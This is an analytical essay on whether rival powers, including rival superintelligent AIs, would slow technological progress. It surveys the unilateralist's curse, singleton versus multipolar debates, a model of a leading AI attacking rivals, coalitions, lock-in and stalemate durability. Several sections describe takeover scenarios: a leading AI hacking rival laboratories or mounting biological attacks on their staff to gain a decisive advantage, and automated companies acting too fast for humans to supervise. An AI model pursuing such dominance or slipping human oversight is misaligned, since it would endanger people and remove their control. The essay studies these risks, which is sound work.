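Acemoglu and Robinson call their interpretation speculative. Its weakest part is µ, which they do not measure. They describe the British and German elites as secure and the Russian elite as threatened, but the tsar faced no parliament and appointed every minister, so someone who did not know the outcome might have called him the most secure of all. The evidence that Russian and Austrian rulers feared industry is much stronger than the evidence that they feared it because they were moderately secure. The effect of foreign threats is also easier to see, since policy in Russia and Japan changed soon after a military shock.

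This suggests that change would be faster among evenly matched advanced actors. Each is a foreign threat to the others, so none can safely hold back its own inventors for long. But this pressure lasts only while falling behind is dangerous. If none could conquer another, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, rulers would again be free to block inventions that endangered them at home.

Rulers can also choose between technologies instead of refusing them all. The historian Trebilcock, quoted by Acemoglu and Robinson, found that the Prussian state in the early nineteenth century was interested only in industry with military uses. Acemoglu (2025), in *Nobel Lecture*, similarly links institutions to technology with a framework in which different technological choices lead to different distributions of resources. A government that feared both its rivals and its own population might speed up weapons and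 surveillance while holding back technologies that would make citizens more independent.

### When the most optimistic actor decides

Every model so far gives someone the power to block an invention, but often nobody has that power. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England for hunting. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and became the country's most hated pest.

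Bostrom and colleagues call this pattern the *unilateralist's curse*. In their model, several actors each consider a step that would affect everyone. All of them want what is best for the world, but each can only estimate what the step is worth, with a random error. If p is the chance that one actor wrongly judges a harmful step to be good, the chance that at least one of N actors does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

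Suppose the true value of the step is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor goes ahead by mistake 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and with five it is 58%. Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. With these errors, the chance that at least one would do so by mistake is 97%. The outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, even though no actor in the model is reckless or selfish.

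If a step is instead worth +1 and any of five actors can veto it, at least one will wrongly veto it 58% of the time. A majority vote among the five is wrong only about 3% of the time in either case.

Bostrom and colleagues propose voting as one remedy. They also suggest that actors share their evidence before deciding, though this can be impossible when the evidence is itself dangerous. An actor that cannot consult the others can correct for the unilateralist's curse by itself. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares the problem to auctions, where the winner may well have overpaid, so a sensible bidder bids less than her own estimate. In one version of the model, an actor should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two actors, and above 1 when there are four. Actors can instead follow the law or ask themselves how a vote would go. Even an arbitrary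 rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias.

In 1974 a group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms, because they worried about its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which set guidelines for continuing the research.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history seems to count against their view, since much of what people now call progress came from individuals who ignored the majority. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its case on that concession. Europe benefited from its political divisions in a similar way, because one tolerant ruler was enough for a banned book to be published. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies suppressed new ideas so strongly that some unilateral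 action was a useful correction.

The remedies would work less well among rivals, because they depend on actors who all want the common good and disagree only about what it is. An advanced actor may know that a step is bad for the world and take it anyway because it expects to gain power over the others. Sharing evidence does not prevent this, and a vote helps only if someone can enforce the result.

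### What puts a technology under one rule or the other

Whether a technology needs everyone's consent or only one actor's depends a good deal on the technology itself.

Secrecy prevents vetoes, because nobody can block an invention they don't know about. It also protects less than it seems to. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept the secret. Then the staff of the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it. The governments had as little power to block the article as they'd had to block one another's bombs.

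**Shared inputs** restore a veto. Buchanan and Yoon quote Adam Smith's remark that the Danube was of little use to Bavaria, Austria and Hungary compared with its potential value to a single owner of the whole river. Advanced computer chips are similar today because making them requires Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and American design software. An actor that controls one essential input can block everyone who lacks a substitute, but doing so gives them a strong reason to develop one.

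**Divisibility** determines whether one actor can get anything done alone. A single country could cool the whole planet with sulphate particles, but eradicating a disease requires every country with cases to take part, so any of them can block it. Technologies that are useful in small pieces tend to escape vetoes, because each piece can look too minor to fight over. Opponents have years to stop a project that is worthless until it is complete.

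**Reversibility** determines how often opponents of a step have to win. If the step is permanent, such as publishing a design or releasing an organism that spreads, they must block every attempt, because a single success is enough. If others can undo the step, it may start what Bostrom and colleagues describe as a tug-of-war that drains resources, and the result depends on who is willing to keep going. Restraint is nearly always reversible, since an actor that holds back this year can go ahead next year. Over a long period, this favours permanent steps that one actor can take alone.

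Rivals may be able to block some stages of AI development but not others. They have some chance of blocking the training of a very large model, which needs scarce chips and a visible data centre. Once trained, the model is a file that one actor can copy in secret, run in many places or publish, and nobody can recall the copies. Using it to transform industry can again be blocked, because factories need land, materials, power and customers. The veto over training may not last. As researchers find ways to reach the same ability with less computing power, more actors will be able to train such a model unseen, and whether it is trained will depend on the most optimistic actor rather than the most reluctant.

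## One superintelligence or several: the debate from 2006 to 2026

Models of vetoes and permits start with a fixed number of actors. Writers on superintelligence have argued mostly about that number, especially about whether one actor would disable or absorb all the others. Bostrom set out the term "singleton" in an essay published in a philosophy journal in 2006. In it, he stated the *singleton hypothesis*, which holds that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton.

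One of his reasons was that the largest units of human organisation have kept growing, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states and nations, and now international institutions as well. He also thought that whoever gained a decisive lead in AI, or in building machines molecule by molecule, could use it to keep everyone else from catching up. Better surveillance would make a singleton easier to form, while wider use of cryptography might make it harder.

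Bostrom left open how fast a singleton would develop technology. A state that stagnates today may lose people to its neighbours, import their inventions or copy their reforms, but a singleton would have no neighbours. This is Hume's argument on a world scale. But Bostrom warned against picturing a singleton as a huge, rigid and unimaginative bureaucracy. It could be a democratic republic full of competing groups, or a machine that enforces a few rules and is otherwise hardly noticeable. It could even deliberately maintain different societies so that a failure in one would not spread to all.

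In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom linked the number of powers to the speed of the *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this took hours or days, the leader would probably finish before any other project had started. If it took decades, several projects could stay roughly level. His example of an intermediate case is a twelve-month takeoff that the leader enters six months before its nearest rival. Progress is slow for nine months, until the AI is doing most of the work of improving itself, and very fast for the last three. When the leader reaches superintelligence, the rival is in its sixth month, three months before its own progress speeds up, and its AI still has roughly human ability.

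Bostrom wrote mostly about economics when he considered worlds in which several powers survive the takeoff. Digital workers would be so cheap to copy that their numbers would grow until wages barely covered the cost of running them. Competition might then eliminate whatever did not help a worker produce, including leisure and possibly consciousness. He imagined a grim future in which technological progress had not slowed, but nobody was able to enjoy the astonishing results. Bostrom also doubted that such a world would stay multipolar. If the first superhuman minds were copies of human brains, for example, they might design better artificial minds, and whoever did so first would have a new chance at a decisive strategic advantage.

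### Many competitors and a very fast economy

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that no single AI project would get far ahead of the others. In an online debate in 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expected one self-improving system to overtake the rest of the world, perhaps within days. Hanson replied that progress comes from many small ideas, which spread among competitors as they do in the rest of the economy.

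Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a competitive world of this kind. An em, short for emulation, is a computer model of a particular person's brain that can think and work as that person would. Factories today can produce machines quickly but cannot produce the skilled people who run them. Once ems can do those jobs, firms can make workers as fast as they make computers. Hanson estimated that the economy would then double about every month, compared with about every fifteen years now.

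No single power rules Hanson's ems (emulated human brains), and their firms, cities and clans of copies of the same person compete fiercely. If he is right, a world with many powers could change faster than anything in history. But Hanson assumes light regulation, which leaves the competitors few ways to stop one another. His forecast is therefore a strong objection to the idea that having many powers is enough to slow progress, but a much weaker objection to the idea that powers able to block one another would slow it.

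His book also shows that the apparent speed of change depends on the observer. A typical em runs at about a thousand times human speed, so a calendar month feels to it like 83 years. An economy that doubled in a month would seem slow to ems, though humans could hardly keep up with it. Similarly, a year of rapid change for humans might feel like centuries of deadlock to evenly matched superintelligences.

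Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes automated companies that speed up until people lose control of them. In the story, firms adopt AI management software, and those that leave the most decisions to it negotiate faster and win more business. Automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities start to trade mainly with each other, forming a "production web". Once they have robotic factories that can build almost anything, they no longer need anyone outside the web. Boards of directors let their automated chief executives act too quickly for humans to supervise, because a slower company would lose to its competitors. Eventually the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need to survive but machines do not.

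No particular company is responsible for this outcome. If one board slows its company down, another company takes the business, and the process continues much as before. Critch calls such a process *robust* and *agent-agnostic*, and gives wars and economies as examples. Any company can speed up alone, but a general slowdown needs all of them to agree, so the overall pace could increase even if all five boards would prefer it slower.

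Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their owners intend), replied to Critch by asking what the machines in this story wanted. He argued that an automated chief executive that really served its shareholders would work as hard to secure their food and oxygen as to build factories, and would tell the board where things were heading. Because the outcome would be disastrous for its own aims, it would have every reason to negotiate with the other machines to avoid it. Christiano thought Critch had assumed a serious bargaining failure among the machines without explaining how it would happen. He also thought looking after humans would cost companies so little that they would hardly fall behind by doing it.

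Critch agreed that his story was about failed bargaining and wished he had said so more clearly, but he thought such a failure was likely. He answered that supporting humans might take very few resources in the long run and still be a decisive handicap early on, when ruthless companies were pulling ahead.

They disagree much less about speed. Christiano's well-behaved companies are also fully automated, belong to the same trading network and produce about as efficiently as possible. The two dispute who benefits from the growth and whether people survive it, but both expect it to be rapid unless the machines or their owners agree to limit it.

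### When the leader can eliminate the rest

Hanson and Critch both assume that many competitors survive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a lag-attack-defence model to examine whether they would. In this model, an attack permanently disables any rival that has not completed its defence, and a completed defence stops every attack.

The leader starts its takeoff at time 0 and the follower starts L later. Both need time T to complete the takeoff. The leader then needs time A to prepare and carry out an attack, and the follower needs time D to prepare a defence. The attack comes at T + A and the defence is ready at L + T + D, so the leader ends up alone if

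T + A < L + T + D

T appears on both sides and cancels out, leaving

A < L + D

This condition favours the leader. If a defence takes longer to prepare than an attack, the leader wins even with no head start. If the head start is longer than the time needed to prepare an attack, the leader strikes before the follower has begun to defend itself.

Nobody knows these times in advance, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat each as a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation. The chance of a single winner is then the chance that L + D − A is greater than zero. The mean of this quantity comes from adding and subtracting the three means, and its standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the three squared standard deviations. In their two examples, where the number after ± is the standard deviation, this gives:

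| Lag, L | Attack time, A | Defence time, D | L + D − A | Chance of a single winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | 57 ± 3.3 | almost 100% |
| 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | −12 ± 4.4 | 0.3% |

Between these extremes, small changes in the lag greatly change the chance of a single winner. If attack takes 30 and defence takes 3, as in the bottom row, that chance is about 5% at a lag of 20, 32% at 25, 75% at 30 and 97% at 35. If the unit is a day, a project three weeks behind is fairly safe, while one five weeks behind is nearly certain to lose.

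Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards parameter values that favour a single winner, partly because cyberattacks favour the attacker at first, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's illustrations, the leader is months ahead, attack and defence take days, and the chance of a single winner is at least 92%. More projects would shorten the lead by filling the gap behind the leader, while sudden jumps in capability would lengthen it.

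A leader that could win might still choose not to attack. Let V be the value it places on winning, F the value of a failed attack and N the value of holding back. It should attack if its chance of success is above

(N − F) / (V − F)

Suppose winning is worth 100 to the leader and holding back is worth 40. If a failed attack leaves it with 30, because its rivals only stop trading with it, the leader should attack whenever its chance of winning is above 14%. If a failed attack destroys the leader, leaving it with 0, that chance must be above 40%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that leaders will nearly always attack unless failure carries a heavy penalty.

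Additional rivals make an attack less attractive because the leader has to disable all of them. If it has an independent 90% chance of disabling each one, it has a 66% chance of disabling four and a 39% chance of disabling nine. If failure means destruction, attacking nine rivals is no longer worthwhile in the example above. The leader would also have to divide its resources among the attacks, slowing each one, and defend against more possible attackers. But if all ten systems run on similar software, a single flaw could let the leader disable all nine rivals at once. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest that a more varied group would be harder to eliminate.

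Doubt about who is ahead also favours defence. The leader began its own defence earlier, so a follower's attack succeeds only if A + L < D. With the values in the top row of the table, A + L is 66 and D is 3, so the follower's attack would fail. A system that knows it leads is almost certain to win with these values. If it thinks there is an even chance that it is behind, its chance of success falls to about 50%. If it is behind, it will have spent its time preparing a useless attack when it needed a defence.

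This is compatible with Fearon's argument that wars happen partly because states hide their strength. Fearon assumes that states can negotiate, whereas Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that their AIs cannot, because a leader could take whatever the follower conceded and attack anyway. If AIs could make binding deals, uncertainty about their strength could cause wars that a deal would have prevented, as it can between Fearon's states.

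The shape of the takeoff determined the outcome in Bostrom's example, but it makes no difference in this model because T cancels out. This result rests on the assumption that a completed defence always works, however much stronger the attacker becomes. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that the shape would matter if the odds depended on the two sides' relative capabilities. The odds very likely would depend on them if the attacker were a superintelligence several months ahead.

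The same assumption makes the model of little use for studying a stalemate. In the model, the surviving AIs coexist because none can harm another, and there are no attacks that ruin a project but leave its owner in place. Ten AIs with completed defences could therefore all develop new technology as fast as they liked.

### Coalitions against the leader

Millidge's essay of January 2026 describes a way for the surviving AIs to restrain each other. He first considers how a leading AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage before its rivals caught up. The quickest way would be to hack their laboratories. He thinks cyberdefence is generally stronger than attack, but suspects that a fully developed superintelligence would be very good at breaking in. A biological attack on rivals' staff might take weeks or months. Gaining political office, or earning enough money to buy up the world's computing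 power, would probably take too long in a close race.

A leader could also win gradually. If a larger AI grows faster because it has more resources, a small lead eventually becomes an enormous one. In Millidge's strategy games, computer-controlled opponents usually lose to a leader who grows this way, while human opponents ally against the leader. He reports that long games usually settle into permanent war between two blocs of almost equal strength. He admits that this tendency to ally is stronger in games than in history, since players can communicate instantly and mostly care about winning, while historical states communicated slowly and had other aims.

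Whether a coalition can contain a leader depends on how fast their capabilities grow. Suppose capability doubles every d months, four rivals are each L months behind the leader, and allies' strengths simply add up. The leader is then 2^(L/d) times as strong as each rival, and it outweighs all four together when 2^(L/d) exceeds 4. A leader with a three-month lead reaches that point if capability doubles in less than six weeks. If capability doubles once a year, the same lead makes it only 1.19 times as strong as each rival, and any two of them can contain it. Adding allies has a limited effect, since quadrupling the number of rivals to sixteen only halves the doubling time the leader needs to outweigh them, to about three weeks.

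Millidge expects the resulting oligopoly to last but concedes that its members might find a way to cooperate. Unlike players in a strategy game, which only one can win, real AIs may care about how much energy and material they have, not only about having more than the others. He thinks the obvious solution would be to divide the universe in proportion to each one's power on Earth. That would remove much of their reason to block one another, and technology could then advance as fast as they wanted.

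### Does AI research get harder?

Millidge's case depends heavily on the premise that AI research has diminishing returns, meaning that each improvement takes more effort than the one before. He pointed to the *scaling laws*, under which each equal gain in how well a model predicts text requires multiplying the resources used to train it. He also noted that AI methods had become more efficient at a steady rate even though the field was growing quickly, and that training a new model took three to six months. In a close race, the leader would therefore have time for only a few rounds of self-improvement before its rivals caught up.

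The evidence has since become less favourable to him. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the *pretraining loss* of the company's models. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing major results in mathematics. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of these figures written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

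This change is striking, but it doesn't show whether research has become easier unless we also know how much more effort and computing power OpenAI put in. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, although AI systems contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and in 2026 it applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power all at once. If so, the average rate may be a better guide than the recent one. From GPT-3.5 to the mathematics model, the loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, or roughly 0.06 a year.

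Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for completing tasks well. Kaplan is the chief scientist of Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. He compared models' losses with their scores on an index of general capability, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, at 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either, at 0.876, but scored 137, below o3.

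There was therefore considerable progress in the years when the loss hardly moved, which makes the recent acceleration look less dramatic. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training. He also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve might result from how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

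Only some direct measures of capability show progress accelerating. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports that two broad capability indices do not show the break in trend that appears in the loss. To explain this difference, METR researchers offer the hypothesis that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an earlier acceleration in three of four measures, around the time developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. The fourth, which allows a model only five attempts at a programming task and no outside tools, rose in a straight line.

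The strongest evidence against Millidge comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research, and found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

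Millidge's premise is weaker than it looked in January, but his conclusion also depends on how close the rivals are, and there the loss figures support it. Mowshowitz quotes Microsoft's result for its own MAI-2 model on OpenAI's test, a loss of 0.819, which is about level with the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. At the rate OpenAI's loss has fallen since February, going from 0.819 to 0.76 would take less than five months. A coalition could manage such a gap if capability doubles once a year, but the gap could be fatal if capability doubles every month.

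### Evenly matched and still accelerating

Suppose Millidge is right about diminishing returns. A simple formula models the effect on the pace of progress: an AI's rate of improvement is proportional to C^β, where C is its capability. Returns diminish if β is less than 1, because doubling the AI's capability then less than doubles its rate of improvement. The table shows a leader and a follower who is always three months behind.

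| β | Leader's advantage at first | Leader's advantage later | Follower's own improvement in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 times | 1.27 times, after 21 months | 64-fold |
| 1, doubling every three months | 2 times | 2 times, after 21 months | 128-fold |
| 2 | 1.33 times | 4 times, after 8 months | 3-fold |

Diminishing returns bring the two closer together, as Millidge expects. When β is 2, the leader pulls away, and one month later its capability would in theory become infinite. But even in the top row, the follower becomes 64 times as capable in less than two years. Millidge thinks that self-improvement with diminishing returns would eventually level off, but in this formula capability keeps growing without limit, though at a falling percentage rate. Diminishing returns can therefore keep several powers evenly matched while all of them progress very rapidly.

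Takahashi gives another reason why fast progress might not produce a single winner. To dominate its rivals, an AI has to predict what they will do, and the number of possibilities usually multiplies with every step it looks ahead. In a game with 30 possible moves each turn, looking one turn further by checking every possibility takes 30 times as much computing power. A player with a thousand times as much computing power as its opponent would see only about two turns further. Takahashi allows that an AI that gains a temporary advantage by luck might make it permanent before the others recover.

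Takahashi is also the only one of these writers to define a multipolar outcome partly by stalled capabilities. This cannot be evidence that rivalry slows technology, because in his scenario the slowdown comes first and several powers survive as a result. He distinguishes this outcome from an "ecosystem" of interdependent AIs that coexist because their capabilities have reached a limit, which is also not caused by rivals blocking one another.

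The number of powers does not by itself determine how fast technology progresses. Hanson's firms and Critch's companies move fast because none needs a competitor's permission, and a singleton could move fast or slowly depending on what it wanted. Several powers would be slow only if they had both a reason and the means to stop each other's projects. Millidge's coalitions come closest to meeting both conditions, but they act against whoever is getting ahead, so their members can keep inventing as long as they keep pace with one another.

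## How a stalemate differs from lock-in

A coalition that restrains every would-be leader might last ten years or ten million. Most work on such long periods instead concerns cases where one power has already won. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that AI able to do any task as well and as cheaply as a human would let such a power preserve chosen features of society for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They argue that this is feasible but say little about how likely it is.

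### Storing goals, pursuing them and enforcing them

A dominant power would have to record what it wants in enough detail to cover situations nobody has imagined. Writing is poor at this. The Bible, for example, contains too little for anyone to work out what its writers would have thought about a dilemma that modern technology creates. A digital mind could hold far more detail, and people could question it. It might be a copy of a human brain, or an AI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the power's founders.

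Computers can preserve such a mind almost perfectly by keeping several copies and restoring whatever most of them agree on. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a year. The chance that most copies are corrupted is about 0.03% with three copies, 0.001% with five, and one in two billion with eleven. This works only if the copies fail independently, so Finnveden and colleagues would spread them across the Earth so that no local disaster could destroy them all.

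The power would also need AI systems that faithfully pursue the stored goals, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Finnveden and colleagues think this problem would be easier for the power than it is for AI developers now. Human-level systems would be enough, and they would not have to outperform rival systems, because the power could ban those. It could therefore tolerate slow and wasteful safety checks.

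Even a loyal system might change its goals as it learned about the world. To guard against this, the power could start up fresh copies of the original mind for each important decision, brief them in different ways and compare their conclusions. It could keep resetting its other systems to a state it had already tested. It could also stop its systems from considering any argument that kept making loyal ones disloyal. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy, or all technological progress, to prevent questions the founders had not answered from coming up.

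The last requirement is that nobody can overthrow the power. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, perhaps because most of the world's great powers set it up together. It would then have to keep others from building weapons of mass destruction, growing into a rival of similar strength, or leaving for space without permission. If necessary, it could assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, or $88,000 a year. Renting that much computing power for each of eight billion people would have cost about seven times the world's annual economic output. If the price fell a thousandfold, it would cost less than 1%.

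Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and enforcement solid, but are less sure that AI systems' goals would never drift. They are most confident that a society could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so while stagnating completely. Alien civilisations aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Hanson objects to talk of "forever", since even a power that ruled the Earth would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

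Much of this plan fails if the power has rivals. It can still store its goals, but it cannot ban competing AI systems, so it has to avoid safety checks that would leave its own systems far behind. It also cannot halt technological progress at home unless it is confident that the others will do the same. Finnveden and colleagues list foreign intervention among the main reasons past governments did not last, and that danger remains in a stalemate.

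### Unwilling to change, or unable

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) described lock-in as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because it depends on who would be making the change. A dictator who could free his subjects tomorrow, but never will, has still settled their future. They instead call a feature locked in once the uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run has fallen sharply. In a stalemate, by contrast, every actor may want great changes and be unable to make them.

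| | Lock-in by a dominant power | Stalemate between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone choose it? | Usually: someone picked the goals and built institutions to protect them | Perhaps nobody: each actor may have wanted a different world |
| What holds it in place? | Loyal AI systems and the absence of serious opponents | Each actor's ability to stop the others |
| What can end it? | Drifting goals, a change of mind at the top, or aliens | A breakthrough, the collapse of one actor, a new alliance, a deal, or escape into space |
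| What stays the same? | Whatever the ruler wants, which may or may not include technology | Large changes that a rival can block, while research and values may keep moving |

A stalemate and lock-in can overlap, because a permanent stalemate would lock in the absence of a world ruler. Lock-in can also happen without anyone planning it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that values might settle by default once people stopped dying of old age, nobody had anything important left to invent, and AI systems pursued all goals equally well.

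States in a stalemate could also each lock in their own values. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill writes that a country could use AI to enforce a constitution within its borders, and that the result could last indefinitely if the country kept a stable share of world power. Three such countries could preserve three ways of life, whereas a single world ruler might preserve only one. MacAskill also worries that a world dictator would never have to defend his moral views against anyone who disagreed. Rival states would keep other views alive, though a ruler could still prevent his own subjects from hearing them.

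A stalemate protects bad regimes as well as good ones. MacAskill points out that a future dictator might not need to repress his people, because he could design new generations to approve of him. If his country were strong enough to be part of a stalemate, outsiders who found this horrifying could do little about it.

A stalemate can also persist when every party would gain by leaving it. Suppose three evenly matched actors each spend 40% of their output on weapons and surveillance aimed at the others. If all three cut this to 10%, the balance between them would stay the same and each would have 50% more to spend on other things. But an actor that made the cut alone might not survive. A single ruler who wasted 40% of the world's output could just stop, while the rivals would need an agreement that each could trust, such as a treaty enforced by an AI they had built together.

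### Whether competition would go on changing values

A stalemate might keep borders where they are and still let values change. Suppose two AIs build improved successors. One checks carefully that each successor shares its values, while the other accepts any strong successor that roughly resembles it. If both would otherwise grow 10% a year, but the checks slow the careful AI to 9%, its share of their combined resources falls from half to about 29% in a century. A growing share of the world would then belong to AIs that cared less about passing on particular values.

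The usual reply is that a patient AI can adopt whatever strategy works best now and pursue its own values later, once it has the resources. This assumes that its successors will still hold those values. Making sure they do takes the same careful checking that slowed the AI down, so patience alone does not remove the pressure.

If competition keeps shaping values, early decisions could still matter a great deal. Species alive today still carry many features of their remote ancestors, despite hundreds of millions of years of competition. An exact set of values would probably not survive, so anyone trying to influence the distant future would have to rely on this kind of partial inheritance.

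The pressure should weaken once there is little left to invent, a point that MacAskill and others call *technological maturity*. A reckless designer of successors would then find few improvements. MacAskill also expects political upheavals to become rarer at that point, because new technologies have caused so many of them. He thinks a balance of power could last for ever if defence had a large advantage both on the way to technological maturity and afterwards.

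This is a problem for the idea of a slow stalemate. If rivals hold technology back, they take longer to reach technological maturity, and until then any of them might find an invention that overcomes the others' defences. Rivals that stayed balanced while advancing quickly would get through this dangerous period sooner, but they would also face the dangerous inventions in quicker succession.

### How long a stalemate might last

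If a stalemate has the same chance p of collapsing every year, its chance of lasting n years is (1 − p)^n. Its half-life, the number of years after which it has a 50% chance of having collapsed, is ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p).

| Yearly chance of collapse | Half-life in years | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 37% | 0.004% | practically never |
| 0.1% | 693 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
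| 0.01% | about 6,900 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.0001% | about 690,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

The bottom row matches an estimate by Ord, which Finnveden and colleagues cite, that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of permanently ending human civilisation. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a stalemate would therefore need a lower risk of failure per century, from all causes including war, than the risk that natural disasters pose to civilisation.

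We can learn little from the cold war about which row is realistic. The nuclear balance lasted 42 years, from the first Soviet bomb test in 1949 to the break-up of the Soviet Union in 1991. It had a 66% chance of lasting that long if the yearly risk was 1%, and a 99.6% chance if the risk was 0.01%.

The way it ended shows that a stalemate can also fail because one of its members collapses, even if relations between the members are stable. If three actors each have a 1% chance of internal collapse every year, and the loss of any one ends the stalemate, its half-life is only 23 years.

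These figures all assume a constant risk, which is unlikely for several reasons. One is that nobody knows the true risk at the start. If it is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, the stalemate has a 45% chance of lasting a thousand years, whereas a constant risk halfway between the two would give it less than 1%. Fragile stalemates tend to collapse early, so one that has lasted for centuries is probably among the sturdier ones.

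The actors may also reduce the risk over time. MacAskill describes a world government that can secure its position for ten years, uses those years to secure the next twenty, and then uses those to secure the next forty. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. If each stage has a 90% chance of succeeding, the government has a 48% chance of getting through the first seven, which last a total of 1,270 years. If its chance of surviving each decade stayed at 90%, its chance of lasting that long would be about one in 650,000.

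Rivals would find it harder to reduce the risk because of the security dilemma that Jervis described, in which the steps one side takes to protect itself make the others less safe. The risk falls reliably only if they choose measures that make all of them safer, such as weapons that can survive a surprise attack but cannot carry one out.

Faster thinking could raise the risk per year. Finnveden and colleagues note that human decisions and inventions drive most wars and shifts of power, so AI that thinks much faster could bring many more of both each year. Hanson imagines a typical em running a thousand times faster than a human. If events sped up that much, a half-life of 69 years would shrink to about 25 days. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that human leaders might need unusually stable institutions just to stay in power, and safe, for the rest of their natural lives.

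Even a small annual chance of permanent lock-in adds up over a long enough time. If a stalemate has a 0.2% chance each year of giving way to a ruler who can never lose control, the chance of this happening within a thousand years is 86%. The rivals can avoid this only by making the annual chance fall towards zero, and the stalemate would then be close to a form of lock-in itself.

### Escape into space

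On Earth, rivals can watch and threaten one another because they are close together. An actor that expanded into space could get out of its rivals' reach and would find far more energy there. The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an actor that collected a millionth of that light would have about 2,000 times as much energy as the Earth receives.

A stalemate could end long before anyone travelled to another star. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a forum post, argues that the first actor to start building a *Dyson swarm*, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, would have a good chance of a decisive strategic advantage if AI had not already settled the matter. A comment on the post suggests this is probably only 10 to 35 years away. Another comment questions whether anything specific to settling the solar system adds to the first mover's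 advantage. If a swarm would bring its owner lasting dominance, rivals would have more reason to block it than to block almost anything else.

The United States may soon be in a position to try to keep rivals out of space. SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *SpaceX has a monopoly — but that’s not a problem* (2026), says the company has launched more than 80% of the world's mass to orbit each year since 2023. In a November 2026 podcast from Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of launch capacity once its giant Starship rocket is flying, and whether the country could then "pull up the ladder" on rivals. RAND's *Blind Spot Indicators for Space* projects that China is unlikely to overtake the United States in annual launches, though it could.

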